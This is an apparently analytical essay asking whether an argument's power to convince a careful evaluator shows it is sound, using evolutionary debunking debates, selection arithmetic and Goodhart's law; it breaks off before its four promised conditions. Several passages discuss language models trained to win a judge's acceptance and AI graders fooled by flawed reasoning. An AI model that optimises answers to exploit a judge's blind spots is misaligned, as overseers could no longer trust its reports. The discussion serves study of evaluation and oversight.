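# Does an Argument's Power to Convince a Careful Evaluator Show That It Is Sound?

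## From evolved moral beliefs to arguments selected because they convince

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because its causes are unconnected with its truth. The belief may still be true. A man who expects a share price to rise because a fortune cookie contained the company's name may be right, but once he remembers where the expectation came from, he has no reason to hold it. Many of the debunking arguments philosophers now discuss concern morality. According to these arguments, evolution gave humans certain moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors leave offspring, and leaving offspring has no obvious link to moral truth.

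Arguments can have a history of the same kind. A barrister tries four drafts of a closing speech on colleagues and delivers the one that convinced most of them. A developer trains a language model by rewarding it each time a judge accepts its answer. In both cases, the result reaches a listener because it convinced somebody, and a listener who learns this may well trust her own conviction less. In this report, selection for persuasiveness means any process that keeps or rewards arguments because they convince an evaluator, the person or system that weighs an argument and accepts or rejects it. How much the listener should lower her trust is an open question. The dispute over evolution and morality is a good place to start, because philosophers have worked out both the case for distrust and a reply to it in some detail.

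### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aimed the accusation at realists about value, by which she means people who hold that at least some evaluative truths do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. Evaluative truths are truths about what is good, what is right or wrong, and what people have reason to do. Evaluative attitudes range from raw desires to considered moral judgements. On a realist view, Hitler was depraved and would remain so even if everyone came to admire him after full reflection.

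The dilemma rests on the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make. A creature that took a threat to its life as a reason to seek it out, or kinship as a reason to attack, would not have lasted long. Creatures with the opposite tendencies left more descendants. Street finds evidence of this influence in judgements that recur across cultures and periods, such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that people should return favours. She notes that people could, logically, have believed instead that they owe more to strangers than to their children, that a kindness is a reason to harm the benefactor, or that altruists deserve punishment, but these are not among people's deepest convictions. She adds that chimpanzees seem to experience another's grooming or sharing of food as calling for help in return,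 which suggests that this tendency is older than our species.

On her account, people inherit an unreflective pull towards helping those who help them, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than the judgement that they ought to help. The capacity to put such a pull into words and question it came late, and people do reject what their inherited leanings suggest. She claims only that different leanings would have produced a different morality. If humans had evolved to be like lions, with males strongly inclined to kill offspring not their own and females little inclined to hold it against them, considered human judgements about infanticide would presumably differ too. Her philosophical conclusions are conditional on this evolutionary account being roughly right.

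A realist who accepts the premise must explain how selection relates to the independent truths, and can either deny or assert a relation.

If the realist denies this, then selection pushed human judgement in directions unrelated to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but the range of logically possible evaluative judgements is so large that selection would have led people to the true ones only by extraordinary luck. Without that luck, most evaluative judgements are probably false, a more sceptical conclusion than realists expected.

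An obvious objection is that people can correct these distortions by reflecting on their values, as they have done for centuries, changing many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but denies that it can correct the distortions. She argues that we can test a value only against other values, so if natural selection distorted all the values we started with, it also distorted the ones we use for testing. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

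The realist may instead assert a relation. The natural version, which Street calls the tracking account, is that grasping evaluative truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so the capacity spread. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something similar when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's neck. The tracking account is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. Its rival, the adaptive link account, is that a tendency to judge, say, that one should return favours spread because it linked a circumstance (someone has helped me) to a useful response (helping back), regardless of whether the judgement was true. A reflex links a hot surface to the withdrawal of the hand in much the same way.

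Street thinks that the adaptive link account is much better than the realist's. It explains the same facts with fewer assumptions, since it doesn't need independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator has an obvious survival benefit, but the moral truths that many realists believe in have no causal powers, so a realist who says that grasping them helped our ancestors survive must explain how. Finally, only the adaptive link account makes sense of some human tendencies. For example, people are strongly inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A realist who thinks this inclination is mistaken can hardly say that it spread because it was true, but it is easy to see how it helped our ancestors reproduce.

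Realists hold that evaluative truths do not depend on our attitudes. Street argues that, if so, selection could have led people towards those truths only by tracking them. If it did not track them, any match between people's evaluative beliefs and the truth would be a matter of chance. Street avoids the dilemma by rejecting realism and holding that evaluative truth depends on evaluative attitudes.

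### The third-factor reply

Several realists think that this last step fails, because two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, borrows an everyday example. Someone sees a fire in the fireplace and believes that smoke is coming out of the chimney. Neither the smoke nor the belief caused the other. The fire explains both, and nobody thinks the belief is suspect just because the smoke didn't cause it.

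The fire is a third factor, which explains both why people hold certain beliefs and why those beliefs are true, so that the two correlate without one causing the other. Killoren finds the same pattern in ethics. Suppose a bystander watches a hoodlum set a cat alight. The fact that this causes the cat pain makes the act wrong and also makes the bystander believe that it is wrong. The belief and the wrongness are then "explanatory siblings", because the same fact explains both and neither explains the other.

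David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, used the pattern to answer the challenge that realists face over moral knowledge. He argued that the strongest version of the challenge is to explain the correlation between our normative beliefs and the independent normative truths. He proposed an evolutionary explanation that relies on a pre-established harmony, which is agreement secured by an earlier arrangement, as when two clocks agree because the same person set both.

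The blog Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the explanation. Realists of Enoch's sort cannot say that moral facts cause moral beliefs, since they hold that moral facts cause nothing. Nor can they say that beliefs make up the moral facts, since the facts would then depend on the beliefs. So they need a third factor that explains both. Natural selection favoured beliefs and desires that served survival, including a high regard for survival itself. The explanation also assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, then selection pushed people's beliefs towards some moral truths by pushing them towards what serves survival.

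Enoch can therefore accept the adaptive link account more or less in full. In his story, our ancestors do not detect moral truths, and selection does not respond to them. His moral claim is also modest, since survival need not be the highest good, or even good in itself, so long as other goods depend on it for creatures like us. Realists admit that people often get morality wrong, so the correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths is loose, and a loose explanation of it is enough. Given a rough initial match, people could then improve on it by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Street's remark about contaminated tools does not rule this out, because it presupposes that selection and moral truth are unrelated. Enoch concedes that some luck remains, since selection happened to favour something good. But he counts it as progress to replace a separate coincidence for every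 true moral belief with a single one. Critics reply that the claim about survival is itself one of the beliefs under suspicion.

Erik Wielenberg's version, as summarized in Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, takes evolved cognitive faculties such as reason as the third factor. These faculties lead creatures to believe that they have rights, and if there are rights at all, any creature with these faculties has them. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts instead from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He argues that if this claim is true, selection made useful things pleasant, which made them both valued and good, and that if it is false, most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false whatever evolution did.

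### The persuasion version

People who resist moral scepticism often say that they are surer of their basic moral intuitions than they could ever be of some obscure philosophical argument. According to a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, the debunker can explain even why those intuitions feel persuasive, and that explanation could be true even if the intuitions are false. Anyone who accepts it can no longer cite the strength of the feeling in reply, because the feeling is part of what the debunker has explained.

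The same thought applies to an argument that somebody selected because it convinces. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so its conclusion is also true. The evaluator can reason as follows.

1. This argument reached me because it convinces evaluators like me.
2. Convincing evaluators like me is not the same as being sound.
3. So my conviction needs an explanation that connects it to soundness.

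If no such explanation exists, the debunker adds, her conviction gives her no reason to think the argument sound.

Premise 1 is a claim about an argument's history, and it can hold to different degrees. An essayist who cuts a paragraph that bored her friends has selected slightly for persuasiveness, while someone who tests thousands of variants and keeps the most convincing one has selected for it much more strongly. Premise 2 is true by definition. Persuasiveness is the probability that a given evaluator accepts the conclusion after considering the argument, so unlike soundness, it varies with the audience. They would be different properties even if they coincided in every actual case.

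Step 3 does not strictly follow from the premises without a further principle, roughly that anyone who learns she holds a belief for reasons distinct from its truth must be able to explain how those reasons are connected to its truth, or else stop relying on the belief. Street relies on a similar principle when she requires realists to explain how selection relates to moral truth. Even with this principle, step 3 is only a demand for an explanation. It does not imply that the argument is unsound, or that it probably is.

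The evaluator has three possible replies. She can deny any connection between an argument's soundness and its selection, but then she is in the drifting boat, and any sound argument that convinces her does so by luck. She can claim that the argument reached her because it is sound. This is sometimes true, as when a teacher discards every incorrect proof of a theorem and then chooses the clearest of the rest. But the barrister counted only how many colleagues he won over, and in a process like his, soundness can make a difference only through its effect on listeners. Her third reply is the counterpart of Enoch's, and the obvious candidate for the third factor is her own competence. If the features that convince her are by and large the ones that make arguments sound, a process that selects arguments for convincing her will tend to pick sound ones without testing for soundness.

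The analogy is imperfect in two ways, one that favours the evaluator and one that counts against her. On Street's account, natural selection shaped the attitudes people use to assess their values. Selection for persuasiveness acts on the arguments, while the evaluator's arithmetic or chemistry comes from elsewhere, so she has a better claim than the moral realist to a standard that selection has not distorted. But natural selection never favoured moral beliefs because they were false, whereas a persuader defending a false claim benefits from the particular mistakes this evaluator is prone to make, and may look for them.

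### Soundness, true conclusions and persuasiveness

Street and her critics disagree about whether certain beliefs are likely to be true, while the persuasion version of the debate is about whether arguments are sound. These questions differ because an argument can be unsound even when its conclusion is true.

"Every multiple of four is even, and 36 is a multiple of four, so 36 is even" is a sound argument. "All animals that live in the sea are mammals, and whales live in the sea, so whales are mammals" is unsound, although its conclusion is true and follows from the premises. The first premise is false, so anyone who came to believe the conclusion this way was lucky to be right.

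A convincing argument can have a false conclusion. A game show contestant picks one of three closed doors, one of which hides a prize. The host knows where the prize is and always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick. The host then offers the contestant a switch to the other closed door. Switching wins two times in three, because the original choice is right only one time in three. Yet many intelligent people are convinced by the argument that switching makes no difference because two doors remain and the prize is behind one of them.

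A sound argument may also fail to convince. A correct proof that runs to four hundred pages can leave nearly every reader undecided.

Most experiments measure whether the conclusion a judge accepts is true, not whether the argument for it is sound. Experimenters usually choose questions they already know the answers to, have one or more advisers argue before a judge, and count how often the judge ends up with the right answer. Having an answer key makes the counting easy. To score soundness, someone competent would have to check every premise and step of every argument, and on hard questions competent people might disagree about the result.

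The two measures can differ widely. Imagine a judge who hears 100 arguments, of which 30 are sound, 40 are bad arguments for true conclusions and 30 have false conclusions. She accepts every argument with a true conclusion and rejects the rest, perhaps because she knew most of the answers beforehand. Her record is perfect when scored against the answer key, but only 30 of the 70 arguments she accepted, or about 43 per cent, were sound.

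Every sound argument has a true conclusion, so the share of accepted arguments that are sound cannot exceed the share whose conclusions are true. If four in ten of the conclusions that a judge accepts are false, then at least four in ten of the arguments she accepts are unsound. Experiments on truth can therefore set an upper limit on how well acceptance indicates soundness, but not a lower one. For some purposes, the lack of a lower limit hardly matters. A patient who asks whether a drug works wants the right answer and may not care how the doctor argued for it. The lack matters a good deal when the listener has only the argument to go on, because a bad argument that happens to reach a true conclusion might as easily have reached a false one.

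### The careful evaluator

A distracted listener will accept a fair amount of nonsense, so his acceptance is little evidence that an argument is sound. It is harder to say what a careful evaluator's acceptance shows. She has time to recheck a step she accepted too easily, enough relevant knowledge to have a fair chance of noticing a false premise, and the willingness to look for flaws even in arguments whose conclusions she likes.

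"Careful" here describes the evaluator's resources and conduct, not whether her verdicts are right. If a careful evaluator by definition accepted only sound arguments, her acceptance would trivially show that an argument is sound. A careful evaluator may or may not have checks, which are sources of correction beyond her own first impression of the argument, such as a proof checker, an experiment, feedback on her past answers or an opponent who points out mistakes. It helps to know how well she does without checks before asking how much they add.

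A careful evaluator's acceptance correlates with soundness when she accepts a larger share of the sound arguments that reach her than of the unsound ones. Whether she does depends on the subject and on how the arguments reached her, as well as on the evaluator herself. A chemist may be excellent at telling sound arguments from unsound ones in her students' essays but poor at it in texts that somebody has tuned to her blind spots, even if she reads both with equal care. The question is therefore under what conditions a careful evaluator's acceptance correlates with soundness.

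## The case that selection for persuasiveness removes the evidence in being convinced

The debunker can grant that a careful evaluator is good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones when they reach her in no particular order. But if the producer of the arguments can keep searching until he finds one she accepts, the debunker claims that her conviction is hardly any evidence that the argument is sound, so she should go back to roughly the view she held before she read it. The debunker does not claim that the conclusions of such arguments are false, or even that they are false more often than other conclusions.

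### Ten versions of one argument

Suppose that one in ten of the claims an evaluator considers is true. When she hears a single argument for a claim, she accepts it 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. She is therefore four times as likely to accept an argument for a true claim as one for a false claim, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the ratio were 1, her acceptance would be no evidence that the claim was true.

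Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The evaluator accepts 80 of the true ones and 180 of the false ones, so a claim she accepts is true with probability 80/260, or 31 per cent. That is far from certain, but about three times the 10 per cent she started with.

Now suppose the producer writes ten independent versions of each argument, tries them on someone who reacts exactly as she does, and shows her one that passes. For a false claim, each version fails with probability 0.8, so all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the producer finds a passing version for 89 per cent of false claims. For a true claim, all ten versions fail only about once in ten million times, so he almost always finds one. She now accepts 100 true claims and about 803 false ones. The ratio of the acceptance rate for true claims to that for false claims is 1.12, and a claim she accepts has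 an 11 per cent chance of being true.

| Versions tried | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 31% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.67 | 23% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 1.49 | 14% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 10% |

The evaluator reads as carefully as before, but after a search through ten versions, at most 11 per cent of the arguments she accepts have true conclusions, so at most 11 per cent are sound.

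The calculation assumes that producers search equally hard whether their claims are true or false. If people with true claims send in their first draft and only people with false claims try ten, she accepts 80 true claims and 803 false ones. An accepted claim then has a 9 per cent probability of being true, and her acceptance counts slightly against it. The calculation also assumes that she never hears about the failures. Learning that all ten versions had failed would give her almost conclusive evidence that the claim was false, but the producer has no reason to tell her.

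The calculation's main assumption is that she accepts or rejects each version independently of the others. Real versions of an argument share a conclusion and usually most of their premises. If she rejects one version because she knows that a shared premise is false, rewording it will not convince her. In the extreme case, she accepts all ten versions or rejects all ten, so ten are no more likely to convince her than one, and the ratio stays at 4. Independence is more plausible when her mistakes depend on the phrasing, the order of the steps or the choice of example. People who answer the debunker by appealing to her competence have to dispute this assumption.

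Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same formula to science. He imagined several teams independently testing one hypothesis, instead of ten versions of an argument, with readers paying attention if at least one team reports a statistically significant effect. Studies usually allow 5 per cent false positives rather than 20. If the other numbers stay the same, a reported effect has a 64 per cent chance of being real when one team tests for it and a 22 per cent chance when ten do. The chance falls even if no team cheats or knows that the others exist, because readers do the selecting when they notice only the positive result.

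In a reply to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that his model severely understates how much evidence studies provide. The ten-version calculation also discards important evidence, since it records whether the argument convinced the evaluator but not how strongly.

### Evidence that somebody chose

An evaluator who suspects that an argument came from a search has to ask how it was chosen. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips. If he chose the three flips before tossing the coin, the probability is 89 per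 cent. If he wants his listener to believe the coin favours heads and names three heads whenever he gets at least three, it is 59 per cent. If he reports every head he sees, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

Similarly, switching is the better choice in the three-door game show only because the host always opens a losing door. If he offered the switch only to contestants who had already picked the prize, switching would always lose.

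Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people handle selected evidence. They paired 414 undergraduates as senders and receivers for thirty rounds. In each round an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were marked A and 10 per cent D. In the yellow urn these shares were reversed, and in both urns B and C fell in between. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball (or three, in some sessions). The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more the higher this estimate was, whatever the urn's colour.

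Senders could not forge a ball, but how strongly an A supports red still depends on how many balls the sender had to choose from. An A makes red 82 per cent likely if he drew one ball, but only 60 per cent likely if he drew ten and shows the best, because ten draws from a yellow urn include at least one A about 65 per cent of the time. With fifty draws, an A is almost no evidence of red.

The same arithmetic also shows, less helpfully for the debunker, that selection makes poor results more informative even as it makes good ones less so. A B from a single draw slightly favours red, but if B is the best of ten, the probability that the urn is red is below 1 per cent. The predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess therefore barely falls when the number of balls rises from one to ten, from 0.48 to 0.45. It drops to 0.05 only at fifty.

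A reader commenting on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* made a similar point about a hired advocate. The advocate's listener should compare his case with the one he could have made if the evidence were evenly balanced, and become less confident in his conclusion if his actual case is weaker. But this helps only if she hears the weak cases, and she won't if a producer shows her nothing until he has a version that passes.

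The students partly understood the problem. When senders had more balls to choose from, they showed better ones, and receivers discounted them more. A minority of senders declined to show flattering balls from a yellow urn, which made their messages more informative than the theory predicts. But receivers still guessed too high in every condition, although they knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn. Someone reading a polished essay rarely knows how many drafts came before it. In an earlier disclosure game, Jin and colleagues (2015) found that receivers were not sceptical enough about information the sender withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

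Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that in theory a decision-maker may obtain all the relevant information even from a single interested party, provided she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and that party's preferences. The debunker can accept this result and reply that people reading an argument on an unfamiliar subject seldom meet those conditions.

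### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. Here the goal is soundness and the proxy is persuasiveness.

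Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing whatever scores highest also chooses large errors in its favour. They say no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone and gets tall players, but not the best ones. Likewise, an argument chosen for its persuasiveness owes its effect partly to whatever merit it has and partly to how well it happens to suit the reader.

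Regressional error is also the easiest form for an evaluator to correct. Suppose that the strength she perceives in arguments follows a bell curve, with the same spread for true and false claims but a higher average for true ones, and that her original threshold accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If she knows that the producer always shows her the strongest of ten independent versions, she can raise the threshold until only 20 per cent of false claims pass again. About 99 per cent of true claims still pass. A claim she accepts then has a 35 per cent chance of being true, slightly higher than with no search.

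So a search through ten versions brings the probability down to 11 per cent only if the evaluator keeps her old standard, either because she doesn't know about the search or because she cannot grade arguments finely enough to set a higher one. The receivers in the urn experiment could not set a higher standard, since no letter ranked above A. Farina and colleagues note that when signals vary continuously, more selection can under some conditions make them more informative.

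The debunker's best answer relies on rare, extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selection does only mild harm. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than equally large values of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the highest scores. For an evaluator, such an error would be an argument for a false claim that convinces her more than any sound argument could. If a few such arguments exist, a long enough search will find one, and requiring arguments to be more convincing will exclude the sound ones first. Nobody knows how common such arguments are for a careful human reader, and the strongest version of the debunker's case depends on that.

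In the extremal form, selection pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has seen it work. Suppose a historian has learned to trust articles with many precise references, because only careful authors supply them in the articles she normally reads. Her habit may be useless on a text that someone picked from thousands because it looked well referenced. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because ordinary cases give little warning of it.

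The adversarial form requires someone else with a goal of his own. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, perhaps only a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect it. A commission for every customer convinced is a reward of the same kind, and a salesman can earn it by improving his product or by learning what his customers fail to check. (The remaining form, causal, covers cases where intervening on a measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.)

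### Why a persuader's search may be worse than evolution

Street argues that natural selection shaped moral beliefs without regard to their truth. But it was not a search for the places where human moral judgement goes wrong. A conviction mattered only through the behaviour it produced, so selection did not favour moral errors that had no effect on reproduction.

A persuader chooses arguments by whether they convince the evaluator. If an argument for a false claim convinces her, it does so because she made a mistake, even if an excusable one. Searching for versions of such an argument that convince her therefore means searching for her mistakes, whether or not the persuader intends to.

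Suppose a charity tests 1,000 appeals for a school programme that does not work, and keeps the one that convinces the most readers. Suppose too that readers give too much weight to precise figures, and that the winning appeal says attendance rose by 23.7 per cent but omits that it rose just as much in other schools. Its writer may sincerely believe in the programme, and nobody at the charity needs to know why the appeal worked. The same could happen when a developer rewards a language model for answers that a judge accepts, though only experiments can show how often it does.

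*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* recalls an objection, which no longer much bothers its author, that the adversarial form is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. The charity example shows how the two kinds of definition can overlap. It involves no adversary, yet the charity sends out an appeal that a deceiver who knew the readers' weakness might have written.

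A persuader can also target a particular person and claim, testing drafts on that person, whereas evolution shaped the moral tendencies of a whole species over many generations. The debunker therefore thinks an evaluator facing a determined search is worse off than the moral realist. The realist has to worry that her beliefs match the truth only by luck, while the evaluator has to worry that, when the claim is false, the search has found precisely an argument that she will wrongly accept.

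### What the argument leaves standing

This argument does not apply to claims the evaluator can verify for herself. If a persuader says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, she can multiply the two numbers, and it doesn't matter how many ways of presenting the claim he tried first. Selection undermines the inference from "this convinced me" to "this is probably true", but she does not need that inference here.

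The evaluator also can't ignore an argument just because somebody selected it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to assume that her opponent is hiding others that would help her, and the facts he cites still count as evidence.

A second opinion can restore some of the evidence that the search removed, provided that the producer did not also select the argument to persuade the second evaluator. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued similarly in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication makes a research finding more likely to be true. In the ten-version example, suppose the evaluator passes the selected argument to a colleague who is as good a judge as she is, whose mistakes are independent of hers, and who was not used to test the drafts.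 If the colleague also accepts it, the probability that the claim is true rises from 11 to 33 per cent.

Checking only the facts a persuader presents is less useful, because it does not reveal what he left out. Every ball in the urn experiment was genuine, and the receivers still guessed too high. To escape the effects of selection, the evaluator has to verify the conclusion itself or find evidence the persuader did not choose.

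## The third-factor reply: a competent evaluator is convinced by what makes an argument sound

Defenders of the evaluator's competence will deny the ten-version calculation's assumption that each new draft gives her a fresh chance to make a mistake. If she responds to the evidence and not to the wording, a producer searching for arguments that convince her will do best with claims that have good evidence, even if he doesn't care about the truth.

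### The reply, premise by premise

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Enoch says little about extending his explanation of moral beliefs to other subjects, except that it would require some counterpart to the goodness of evolution's aims. For persuasion, the evaluator's competence can supply one:

1. Selection for persuasiveness favours arguments that convince this evaluator.
2. What convinces a competent evaluator is, at least in part, valid inference and good evidence.
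3. So selection for persuasiveness favours sound arguments as a by-product.

The debunker accepts the first premise, since it only says what selection for persuasiveness is.

The second premise corresponds to Enoch's assumption, which Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, quotes as "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good". That is a disputed moral claim, whereas the premise about the evaluator describes a person. On subjects with known answers, an experimenter can test it by giving her good and bad arguments and counting which ones she accepts. (Whether she may assume it without such a test is a separate question.)

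The conclusion holds even if no one aims at soundness. Suppose one of the barrister's four drafts relies on a witness who was abroad on the day of the crime. If his colleagues notice, the draft convinces fewer of them and he drops it, even though he is only counting votes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) makes a similar case for training language models to persuade. A model cannot convince a sceptical judge just by stating an answer, so it has to construct arguments and anticipate objections, which should teach it reasoning that carries over to new problems. But the models in that paper argue against an opponent, so the judge is not the only source of pressure on their arguments.

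The words "at least in part" make the second premise easy to accept, but they also weaken the conclusion. A weak link was enough for Enoch because he was explaining a loose correlation across all of morality, whereas the evaluator wants to know whether to believe one particular argument. Even the search through ten versions slightly favoured truth, but her acceptance was still nearly worthless as evidence. She therefore needs to know how strong the link is.

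### Where her competence might come from

Moral realists struggle to explain why evolution would have given people a grasp of independent moral truths, but some ability to assess arguments is easier to explain. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others gave them. They called this the argumentative theory; Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, calls it the "interactionist theory".

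The theory starts from the problem that if speakers could deceive listeners at will, listeners would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to speak. Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and check whether what he says fits what they already believe. But a listener who relied on these two checks alone would often reject a surprising truth from someone she had no special reason to trust. Arguments help because the speaker can start from premises she already accepts and show her that rejecting his conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. He can then convince her even if she doesn't trust him, as long as she can tell a good argument from a bad one.

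If the theory is right, people acquired this ability partly as a defence against dishonest persuaders, so it suits the evaluator's situation better than an ability that evolved for some other purpose. But our ancestors lived in small bands and argued with people who had prepared only one or two arguments, so the ability may not protect against a persuader who can test thousands of drafts. A listener who checks for coherence also relies on her existing beliefs, so a valid argument from her own false beliefs will pass the check.

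The theory predicts that people judge arguments better than they make them. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, describes people as biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's, especially if they disagree with the conclusion. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge the same argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. They asked 237 people to solve five short logical problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters falsely told each participant that she had given a different answer, and presented her own answer and reason as another person's.

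About half the participants later said they had noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them. The others rejected their own arguments 56 per cent of the time. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for right answers, so they accepted right ones about 1.7 times as often as wrong ones. This supports the theory, but the ratio is modest. Participants who had answered correctly were also more likely to notice the trick, so the researchers may have excluded many of the best reasoners.

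People do better when they can discuss a problem. In the Wason selection task, they choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Mercier and Sperber report that only about 10 per cent of people succeed alone, while groups reached 80 per cent. Once one member understands the problem, she can usually convince the rest. The transcripts show that most people changed their answers only after thorough arguments had convinced them that they were wrong, not simply because they deferred to whoever seemed cleverest. In work that Mercier reviews, people who saw an argument for the right answer to a similar puzzle were equally likely to change their minds however confident they were in their wrong answer.

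These puzzles have answers that one person can demonstrate to another, and nobody in the group gains by misleading the rest. Mercier says that dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives. A reader may share no incentives with the person who selected the argument, and may have no chance to reply. She may also already agree with the conclusion, and Trouche and colleagues note that people are then worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The evidence from discussion groups therefore shows how well people can judge arguments in good conditions, which a persuader doesn't have to provide.

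### Accepting the argument or only its conclusion

Most of these experiments score whether people reach the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people recognize bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. In that study, 195 adults graded solutions to school mathematics problems. Some solutions were flawless, some had wrong answers, and some reached the right answer by bad reasoning, such as leaving out an essential step or arguing in a circle.

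The graders passed 83 per cent of the flawless solutions and about 20 per cent of those with wrong answers, a ratio of 4.2, close to the ratio of 4 in the ten-version example. They passed about 25 per cent of the flawed solutions with right answers, so a flawless solution was still about 3.3 times as likely to pass as a flawed one with the right answer. This is direct evidence that ordinary people respond to the quality of an argument as well as to the truth of its conclusion, at least in school mathematics. However, the graders detected missing steps at a rate close to chance.

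Nine AI models each caught at least 97 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers, far more than the human graders did. But when the answer was right and the reasoning flawed, GPT 5 caught only 52 per cent, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83 per cent. Sun and colleagues found that the models often solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. In four models whose internal workings they could alter, they replaced the representation of a right answer with that of a wrong one, and many of the verdicts flipped.

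When a model is convinced because it already knows the answer, its conviction is good evidence that the conclusion is true but much weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Knowing answers does not help the model evaluate arguments about questions it cannot solve itself. An evaluator who consults an argument because she does not know the answer needs to be able to judge its steps.

### Whether "third factor" is the right name

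A third factor would have to explain both why the evaluator accepts a conclusion and why it is true. Her competence explains only why she accepts it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes was sound long before she was born, so her skill at following proofs did not make it sound.

An argument's soundness consists in its having true premises and valid steps. These features look like a better candidate for the third factor because they explain the evaluator's acceptance and also make the argument sound, but they are not separate from soundness. If she accepts an argument because she has confirmed the premises and seen that the conclusion follows, her acceptance tracks its soundness in the ordinary way: it depends on the argument being sound, and she would have tended to reject the argument if a step had failed. On empirical questions, it is often easy to see how the truth causes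 the acceptance. For example, a leaking pipe stains the wall, the plumber photographs the stain, and the photograph convinces the landlord that the pipe leaks.

Some empirical arguments rely on a genuine third factor. A falling barometer convinces a sailor that a storm is coming. The storm has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused his belief, but the drop in air pressure explains both the barometer's reading and the storm. Nobody thinks this makes his belief suspect.

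Mathematics is harder to classify, because philosophers who believe in independent mathematical facts usually hold that these facts cause nothing. A reader can still respond to the written steps of a proof, but that doesn't explain why the patterns she finds convincing preserve truth. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that this is easier to explain than moral knowledge, because the physical world seems to have a mathematical structure and people interact with it constantly. The blog concedes that this explanation is less convincing for the more obscure parts of number theory.

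Moral arguments can involve both tracking and a third factor. Suppose someone argues that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a trivial benefit, that a certain farm does so, and that the farm is therefore acting wrongly. The evaluator can see that the conclusion follows, and she can check the second premise by visiting the farm. But if moral facts cause nothing, the truth of the first premise did not help cause her to accept it. To explain why she is right about that premise, a realist needs a genuine third factor, like the cat's pain in Killoren's example.

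The name "third factor" therefore fits the reply best when the reply concerns moral premises. For most other arguments, the reply is a tracking account. Street's objection to tracking accounts of morality does not apply to the evaluator's judgements about pipes, because leaks and stains have causal powers.

### Four conditions for the reply to succeed

Even if good evidence is part of what convinces an evaluator, we don't yet know how strongly her acceptance supports a conclusion when a producer has searched for arguments she will accept. Her acceptance is still good evidence that the conclusion is true if four conditions hold.

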